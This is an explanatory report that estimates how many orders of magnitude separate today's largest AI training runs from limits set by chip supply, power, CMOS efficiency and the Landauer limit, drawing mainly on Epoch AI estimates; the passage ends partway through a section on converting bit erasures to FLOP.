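# Orders of magnitude of compute between today's AI training runs and physical limits

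## What is counted, and how large today's training runs are

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to fit an AI model to data. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Bigger models and more text have tended to give better results, and both require more compute, so the largest training runs have grown year after year. That growth cannot continue forever, because factories make a finite number of chips, the Earth and the Sun supply finite power, and thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. Estimating how far off those limits are requires a unit of compute, the size of today's largest runs, and a rule for converting energy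 into computation.

Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers use for numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure a total, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measure a rate. A laptop that performs 10^12 FLOP/s does 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP in an hour. The largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take that laptop roughly 16 million years. An Nvidia H100, the industry's standard reference chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and would need about 16,000 years. A hundred thousand H100s running at full speed would finish in 58 days.

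People confuse totals with rates most easily when they talk about data centres. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many times the largest data centre could repeat GPT-4's training in a month. At about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, twenty runs a month come to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as the record run. This doesn't mean that anyone trained a model of that size every month. The data centre's rate sets an upper limit, and a run's total depends on how much of the data centre the developer uses and for how long.

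An order of magnitude, or order for short, is a factor of ten. Orders add when quantities multiply, so a run ten orders larger than another is 10^10 times as large. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order and a factor of three is about half an order, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three barely changes a count of twenty or more orders.

### From energy to FLOP

One identity connects a power supply to the size of a training run:

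**FLOP in a run = power × share used for the run × energy efficiency × time**

Power is in watts (joules per second), and the share is the fraction of that power that goes to the run. Energy efficiency is in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J), and time is in seconds. Efficiency must be the sustained figure for the whole site, which is useful operations divided by all the electricity the site draws, including what goes into cooling and into chips waiting for data. Dividing a chip's advertised peak by its rated power would overstate the result.

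A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J uses 5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^12 = 5 × 10^14 joules. Spread over a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), that is an average of 16 megawatts (MW), with the share set to one. In orders of magnitude, power contributes 7.2, efficiency 12 and time 7.5, which add up to 26.7, the base-10 logarithm of 5 × 10^26. Multiplying either the power or the efficiency by ten adds one to that sum.

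The round figure of 10^12 FLOP/J is a little more than twice the efficiency xAI seems to have achieved in the record run, which produced its model Grok 4. The difference is about a third of an order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimated the run's electricity use by starting from 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts per chip. It multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware in the building and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then took three quarters of the result because average draw during training is below the peak. This gives 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10^15 joules, which averages 35 MW over a full year. Dividing the run's total FLOP by this energy gives about 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP/J.

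Power determines only the rate of computation, so a limit on a run's total compute also depends on its duration. From here on, this report assumes a one-year run. Real runs are shorter, and Epoch AI has found economic reasons not to train for much more than nine months. A nine-month run would lower each limit by 0.12 orders of magnitude, and a ten-year run would raise each by one order of magnitude.

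### The largest run with a public estimate

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This report uses a run of that size as its reference run and measures every gap to a physical limit from it. xAI never published the number, so outsiders estimated it, as they do for most large models, for which they have a few methods.

In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly when a developer discloses enough. For an ordinary language model, the total is about 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes four more operations per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters, is listed at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's data,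 which the formula implies came from training on about 16 trillion tokens.

If a model's size is secret but its training hardware is known, training compute can be estimated as chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30–50% in large runs. Epoch's worked example is a 2020 OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

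If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the model's test scores. It fits curves of score against training compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain the unknown model's scores. In tests on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer and so score higher than their training alone would predict.

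The figure for Grok 4 is a hardware-based estimate, and not a very firm one. Epoch started from what it knew of Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Dividing 5 × 10^26 FLOP by 246 million H100-hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the chip's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so xAI would have reached 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch's typical range. The total may be a bit high, as the same chip-hours at 40% utilisation yield 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Or xAI may have done part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast and which Epoch counts the same as any others. Either way, the discrepancy is under 0.2 of an order of magnitude.

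A larger problem is that the record is out of date. No public estimate of training compute has turned up for the closed frontier models of 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training), but he declined to discuss the model's internal details. Nvidia's chief executive said the GPUs were from its Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). SpaceX said in a stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that Grok 5 was in training in May 2026, but the quoted statement doesn't include the run's total compute.

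Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one GB200, a common Grace Blackwell chip, at 2.53 H100s. If OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of these at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the cluster sustained about 10^20 FLOP/s and would have matched the reference run in 58 days. Six months would have given 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about half an order of magnitude more than the reference run. OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor the utilisation, so these figures are possibilities rather than estimates. They do suggest that the largest training run to date could already be that far above the reference run, which would shrink each gap by the same amount. An open forecasting question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), concerns a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, only twice the reference run, and closes in June 2027.

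### How fast the runs have grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or one order every 17 months, and compute for the largest models has grown by about four orders in all. Estimates for earlier periods differ more. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, OpenAI calculated in 2018 that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than an order a year, while researchers who looked at a broader set of models in 2022 found a doubling time of about six months.

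The growth came from more chips, longer runs and better chips. In data since 2018, Epoch AI found the number of chips per run rising 1.69 times a year, training time 1.53 times, and the speed of each chip 1.41 times. On a logarithmic scale more chips account for about two fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, short of the 4.2 times a year that Epoch measured for total compute over the same period, because many entries in the database lack one figure or another.)

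These drivers don't match the terms of the identity one to one. More chips means more power, and longer runs means more seconds, but a faster chip isn't necessarily more efficient. The GB200 does the work of 2.53 H100s, but by Epoch AI's figures its share of a server draws 1,833 watts, against 1,275 for the H100. Power therefore rose by a factor of 1.44, and FLOP per joule by only 1.76. Part of the gain from faster chips comes from this higher power draw, and it belongs with growth in chip numbers and power supply when estimating how long the trend can last.

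The trend also describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

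### What belongs to a run

A change in how developers train models explains the case of GPT-5. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as all the later stages combined, which are known as post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute productively in post-training, mainly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, the same process a finished model uses to answer a user, but here the answers are used for further training.

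It seems right to count compute spent generating training data, since the final model depends on it, but the boundary is hard to draw. When Epoch AI fitted an earlier trend, it left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two systems that play the board game Go, because most of their training compute had gone into simulated games and they distorted the curve. Synthetic data raises a newer problem. If a developer uses a large model to write the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. Epoch AI leaves this question open, and there may be no single right answer. Denain and Wu use a workable definition, which counts all the pretraining and post-training compute that went into a specific model. It leaves out experiments, abandoned models and everything the model does after release.

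Counting only final training runs leaves out most of the compute that developers spend on research. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The third was OpenAI. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

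The OpenAI figure is for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute that year and another $1.8 billion on inference. Those sums come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and the cost of the final runs is an estimate with wide error bars. Denain and Wu measured dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of the operations is probably higher than its share of the spending.

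Still, a tenth is a fair first guess for the share in the identity when the power counted is everything a frontier developer has for research. That share makes the largest run one order of magnitude smaller than the power could support. A developer could recover that order of magnitude by stopping its experiments and putting all of its research compute into a single run, but it could make that gain only once.

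## How far chip production and power supply reach in the next few years

Existing hardware could carry out a training run far larger than the reference run. Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent does about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 40,000 would complete the reference run in that time.

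Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. If the whole site spent a year on one training run, it would perform 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 38 times the reference run, or 1.6 orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gave 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August and projected 1.8 million for early 2027. Using the August figure would lower the result by only 0.1 orders of magnitude. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use the site, so SpaceXAI would have to stop serving its customers there to devote all of it to one run.

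The newest worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported an earlier total of 15 million in January 2026. Running all 20 million for a year would yield 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more than the reference run. Some of those chips were not yet installed, however. If installation takes a quarter of a year, about 16 million were running, which reduces the gap to 2.6 orders.

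Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation lists further reasons for caution. The estimates rest on company revenues and analysts' reports, most of the 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and the total doesn't account for chips that owners have retired. Epoch also compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. This choice hardly changes the rankings, but training in 8-bit arithmetic could raise the totals here by up to 0.3 orders of magnitude.

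The end-of-2025 total is also becoming out of date. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, in line with recent growth, they will add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. The world's yearly capacity would then be 3.1 orders of magnitude above the reference run. Sales by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, are consistent with this growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists shipments of 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

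### What power and chip factories could support by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which would bring the largest run to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, with power the likeliest constraint to bind first and chip production second. (Data and communication delays looked less pressing.)

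Epoch based its power estimate on Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on a cluster of 16,000 H100s that needed up to 27 megawatts, including overheads. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double efficiency again, and that the run would last three times as long. Together, these assumptions reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

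Epoch thought a single site could plausibly supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, had 5 GW of peak capacity spread over nearly 300 buildings, and its utilities' plans implied about 10 GW by the end of the decade. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said sites for 1 GW existed but finding one for 5 GW would be hard. A campus with 1 to 5 GW could support a training run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

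A developer could also spread a run over several sites. Epoch started from a total US data centre capacity of 40 GW and assumed it would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary internet and cloud services would need 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the company with the most AI capacity had a third of it and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would have 8 GW. With different growth rates, the run would have between 2 and 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

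A developer might be able to afford to go further. Epoch estimated that building and running gas plants for the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten, and new power stations waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch therefore didn't count on any supply beyond what utilities and independent analysts already forecast.

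To make an AI chip, a factory etches circuits onto silicon wafers, then joins the finished processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data fast enough to keep them busy. This second step is called advanced packaging. Wafers were plentiful in 2024, since the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Packaging capacity was scarce, and TSMC was more than doubling it during 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. Memory was also scarce, and its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026.

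Epoch projected from these plans that production of AI processors would grow 30% to 100% a year. It assumed that one developer would hold 10% to 40% of the stock and use most of it for training. The median result was 100 million H100-equivalents (with a range from 20 million to 400 million), enough for a single run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If TSMC gave its entire advanced capacity to AI chips, leaving none for phones and laptops, the limits would rise by a factor of four to ten.

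| What the run would use | FLOP | Orders above the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 for a year | 1.9 × 10^28 | 1.6 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025, for a year | 2.5 × 10^29 | 2.7 |
| One campus in 2030, 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Several US sites in 2030, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| One developer's chips in 2030 | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
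| The same, with all of TSMC's advanced capacity | 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 | 3.3 to 4.6 |

I.e., even the most generous row leaves less than five orders.

The upper ends of these ranges seem unlikely to me as forecasts of actual runs.

The chip estimates assume that a developer keeps about 80% of its chips on training for as long as nine months. Denain and Wu's figures, which put final runs at about a tenth of research compute spending, suggest a much smaller share over a full year. Replacing 80% with 10% would lower the chip estimates by 0.9 orders of magnitude and bring the median close to 10^29 FLOP.

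### What companies have built since

Construction reached the bottom of the campus forecast's 2030 range about four years early. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Cooling and power conversion add another 20% to 40% to these figures. The top of the range is still far off. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

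SpaceXAI got Colossus 2 running quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, where Epoch AI suggests it may have expected faster approval. The 2024 forecast left out this kind of workaround when it capped power at the utilities' projections.

Developers' total capacity is growing even faster than their largest sites. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom's chief financial officer spoke of more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, though the financing that had closed when the officer spoke covered a first gigawatt for Anthropic. If even half of these plans are carried out, Epoch's central estimate of 8 GW for a distributed run in 2030 looks low.

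The chip forecast also looks conservative. Epoch estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and that the world stock would have to be about 100 million if one developer could get only a fifth of it. At recent growth rates, the stock would pass 100 million by the end of 2027.

Growth in the largest single sites may be slowing, however. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch expects the largest site then to be Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any larger site due in early 2028 would probably be under construction already. Hyperion could still perform 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, two orders of magnitude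 more than the reference run.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Counted from the reference run, that is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, about 0.4 orders of magnitude above Epoch's 2024 conclusion of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The trend doesn't need to speed up to reach the 2024 figure, since growth of fivefold a year from xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 would reach it in spring 2029.

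### Runs are growing faster than the supply of chips

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the computing power of the total stock of chips will eventually grow at the same rate. Training runs can grow faster than the stock only by using a larger share of it or by lasting longer.

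Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was going on. For runs of constant length, the time until that share reaches some maximum is

**years left = log(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ log(growth of runs ÷ growth of stock)**

If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Rising from 2.5% to 100% is a factor of 40, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, and would take 5.3 years, until around the end of 2030. No developer is likely to get every chip in the world. If the limit is 26%, the figure Epoch used for power in 2024 (a third of all AI capacity, with four fifths of that in one run), the trend runs out in 3.4 years, around the start of 2029. Lengthening a run from three months to a year would do four times the work with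 the same chips and delay either date by two years. Developers can't repeat that for long, because a run that lasts for years finishes with outdated methods.

These dates depend on chip sales. If the stock only doubled each year, a run would reach 100% in four years instead of 5.3. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth is slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant. Buyers may also be between generations of Nvidia chips.

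Counting compute by company shows the same limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers used less than half. Much of the rest went to uses such as choosing posts and advertisements on social media. If the top two started at 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

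### Which gains can happen more than once

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these account for the 2.5-fold annual growth in newly sold computing power (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5).

Spending can't keep rising at 70% a year for long. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. At that growth rate, it would reach 10% of world output in a little over four years and 100% in under nine. Devoting a tenth of world output to AI hardware could therefore add one more order of magnitude, and a larger share could add two at most. After that, spending grows with the economy, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years.

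Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that this decade's increases in compute come mostly from changes that can happen only once. Companies were moving from training clusters that cost millions of dollars to clusters that might cost a trillion, and chipmakers were redesigning general-purpose chips for AI. If AI hadn't transformed the economy by the time those gains ran out, he expected much slower progress.

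Epoch's count of chips supports his view on spending. The industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain a fourfold yearly increase once the leading developers have absorbed the spare chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending is limited to a share of the economy, faster growth would raise that limit. Epoch also doubts that progress would stop abruptly. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding to their stock of chips for years, each generation of chips would be better than the last, and researchers could keep training new models with the compute they had.

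Better chips are the source of growth that can continue, at least for a while. At 49% a year, performance per dollar rises tenfold every 5.8 years. Some of the recent improvement may also be one-off, since price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the 49% rate holds and spending grows 3% a year with the economy, compute will grow by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.7 for the largest runs today. Each further order of magnitude will then take more than five years instead of 17 months.

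Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to manufacture a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing capacity every year. All the AI chips in Epoch's January 2026 count needed a little over 10 GW, according to The Decoder, so each year's output would need nearly a hundred times as much power. At 10^12 FLOP/J, a terawatt running for a year does 3.2 × 10^31 FLOP, which is 4.8 orders of magnitude above the reference run. That year of operation would also use about twice as much electricity as the United States generated in 2023, and the following year's chips would need as much again.

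## How much computation one joule can buy

Terafab's chips would need so much electricity because processors now perform only about 10^12 operations per joule. Engineers have been improving this efficiency for eighty years, which allows more computation without new power stations. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that modern processors do about 10^15 times as much computation per joule as ENIAC, a computer from 1946. Published estimates of the remaining possible improvement range from about two orders of magnitude to more than six, mostly because they count different things.

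### Today's chips at different precisions

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, called its precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits. Schoolbook multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 256 one-bit products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. Developers can do much of their training at 8 bits, and researchers have proposed ways to use 4.

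NVIDIA publishes peak speeds for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs, the generation that followed Blackwell. Dividing each speed by 10^8 watts gives the site's efficiency:

| Precision | Peak speed of the site (FLOP/s) | Efficiency (FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^12 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^20 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

The same hardware is almost nine times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16. Comparing a physical limit for 4-bit arithmetic with a chip's 16-bit speed therefore overstates the room for improvement by nearly an order of magnitude. NVIDIA also advertises 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 4-bit inference but labels that figure "sparse", which means it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

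Sustained efficiency is lower than any of these peaks, largely because moving data takes more energy than arithmetic. Ho and colleagues list typical energies of about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10^-13 J) for a 16-bit operation and 5,000 femtojoules for fetching one bit from external memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations, so a chip has to reuse each number many times to be efficient. An H100 draws 700 watts for 10^15 FLOP/s, or 700 femtojoules per operation. Arithmetic would account for only about a fifth of that.

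At 40% utilisation and full power, the Rubin site would sustain 6 × 10^11 FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers and 3 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 8-bit numbers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) estimates 10^12 FLOP/J for 2026 after allowing for memory, networking, cooling and idle time. This estimate is a judgement in a single-author preprint, but it falls between the two Rubin figures.

Recent gains in energy efficiency have come more from lowering precision than from reducing the energy per operation at a given precision. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency was doubling every two years. Sharma puts the power of a Rubin chip at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which would make it only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as an H100 at 16 bits, but about three times as efficient at 8 bits. Developers can't keep halving the number of bits, because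 each number needs at least one.

### How far ordinary chips can improve

Almost all processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) transistors, tiny switches that open and close as charge flows on and off them. Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency CMOS could reach by adding up the energy that an ideal chip would lose in its transistors and wires. They assumed 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 300 kelvin (K), or 27 °C.

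Ho and colleagues began with the energy a transistor loses each time it switches. Thermodynamics sets a minimum of about 3 × 10^-21 J for erasing a bit, and a transistor needs perhaps ten to a hundred times as much to hold a bit reliably against thermal noise. Earlier analyses had put the minimum for a practical switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 J. Ho and colleagues widened the range slightly, to 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J.

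The next factor is the number of switches per operation. A simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs 368 transistors, and a well-designed one might need 300. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a typical circuit switch in any cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Real chips also need circuitry to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip still uses ten times the roughly 4,800 transistors that a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. Allowing for the same tenfold overhead, the paper sets the upper estimate at 3,000 switches.

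Multiplying the two ranges gives 9 × 10^-19 to 3 × 10^-15 J per operation, so transistor switching alone would allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/J.

Wires lose energy too, because each signal has to charge the wire that carries it. The loss per operation is

**energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²**

A wire's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre for more than a decade and could fall by at most a factor of ten, according to the paper. As transistors shrink, wires could shorten from about 240 nanometres each today to between 12.5 and 190 nanometres. Each switch charges at least one wire, so the number of wires has the same range as the number of switches.

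Voltage matters most, because the loss grows with its square. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Ho and colleagues chose a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With the most favourable value for every input, the wires would allow about 10^19 FLOP/J. (The paper's table lists 1.3 × 10^18, but its inputs multiply to 1.3 × 10^19.) The least favourable values give about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

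Transistors also leak current when they aren't switching. If the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as those in some older designs, they would waste 520 watts. The fin-shaped transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s cut this to about a hundredth of a watt, so the model leaves leakage out.

Finally, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and added the transistor and wire losses in each draw. The resulting limit had a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J at 4 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. They assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the 16-bit limit sixteen times lower, at 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J. That is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Within one standard deviation, the possible improvement is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

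For the Rubin site, the gap is instead a factor of 180 at 16 bits and 340 at 4 bits, or 2.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. The 4-bit gap is larger because Rubin gains only a factor of nine by going from 16 bits to 4, compared with sixteen in the model. For the chip alone, at Sharma's power figures, the gaps shrink to about 150 and 270. Three years of new chips have therefore changed the estimate by much less than its uncertainty.

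Efficiency gains of 40% a year would use up a factor of 200 in less than 16 years. Better transistors alone would take much longer. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reported that IBM's newest experimental process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. Ten gains of that size would give a factor of 200, which would take fifty years at one gain every five years.

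The estimate is a limit for today's kind of chip, not one set by physics. Ho and colleagues excluded analog circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes, designs that compute inside the memory, and circuits that recover their switching energy. They also measured only the short wires inside the arithmetic units, not the far longer ones to memory, so a real training run would get less computation per joule than the limit even on a perfect chip.

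The human brain is weak evidence that some kind of hardware can be more efficient than today's. It runs on about 20 watts, and Sharma cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second, which would make it 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J. But neuroscientists disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain, which alone accounts for the hundredfold range.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

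In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat when it destroys information. Consider a memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1, and suppose the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy (a logarithmic measure of the number of possible states) has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, according to the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this requires heat of at least

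**E = kT ln 2**

At 300 K, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 J. This minimum is the Landauer limit, and it allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule.

Ordinary logic erases information all the time. An AND gate, a basic building block of a processor, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't preserve which one it was.

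Bérut and colleagues verified the Landauer limit in 2012 by measuring the heat from erasing a single bit (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, *Bridging the Band Gap*, 2021). In 2016 another group flipped a magnetic bit at 300 K with 4.2 × 10^-21 J, about 44% above the minimum. Some philosophers of physics still call the usual derivations of the limit circular, though other researchers have derived it more generally from the second law.

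These experiments don't show that a fast computer could work at the limit. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer showed in 2020 that erasing a bit takes more than kT ln 2 of energy unless the erasure is infinitely slow, and that the extra energy is inversely proportional to the time allowed.

### From erasures to floating-point operations

The Landauer limit sets the maximum number of bits that one joule can erase, but training compute is measured in floating-point operations. Converting between them requires assuming how many bits each operation erases, and published assumptions differ by a factor of 100,000.

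Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the lowest figure, about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 of current chips. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps.

Ten erasures seem too few for ordinary circuits. An 8-bit multiplier contains dozens of gates, and each AND gate destroys information, whether or not that information would have appeared in the final answer. To erase only ten bits, the circuit would have to preserve almost everything until the end, which is a form of reversible computing. Forethought nevertheless presents the figure as a ballpark limit for non-reversible computing, in what it calls a rough research note.

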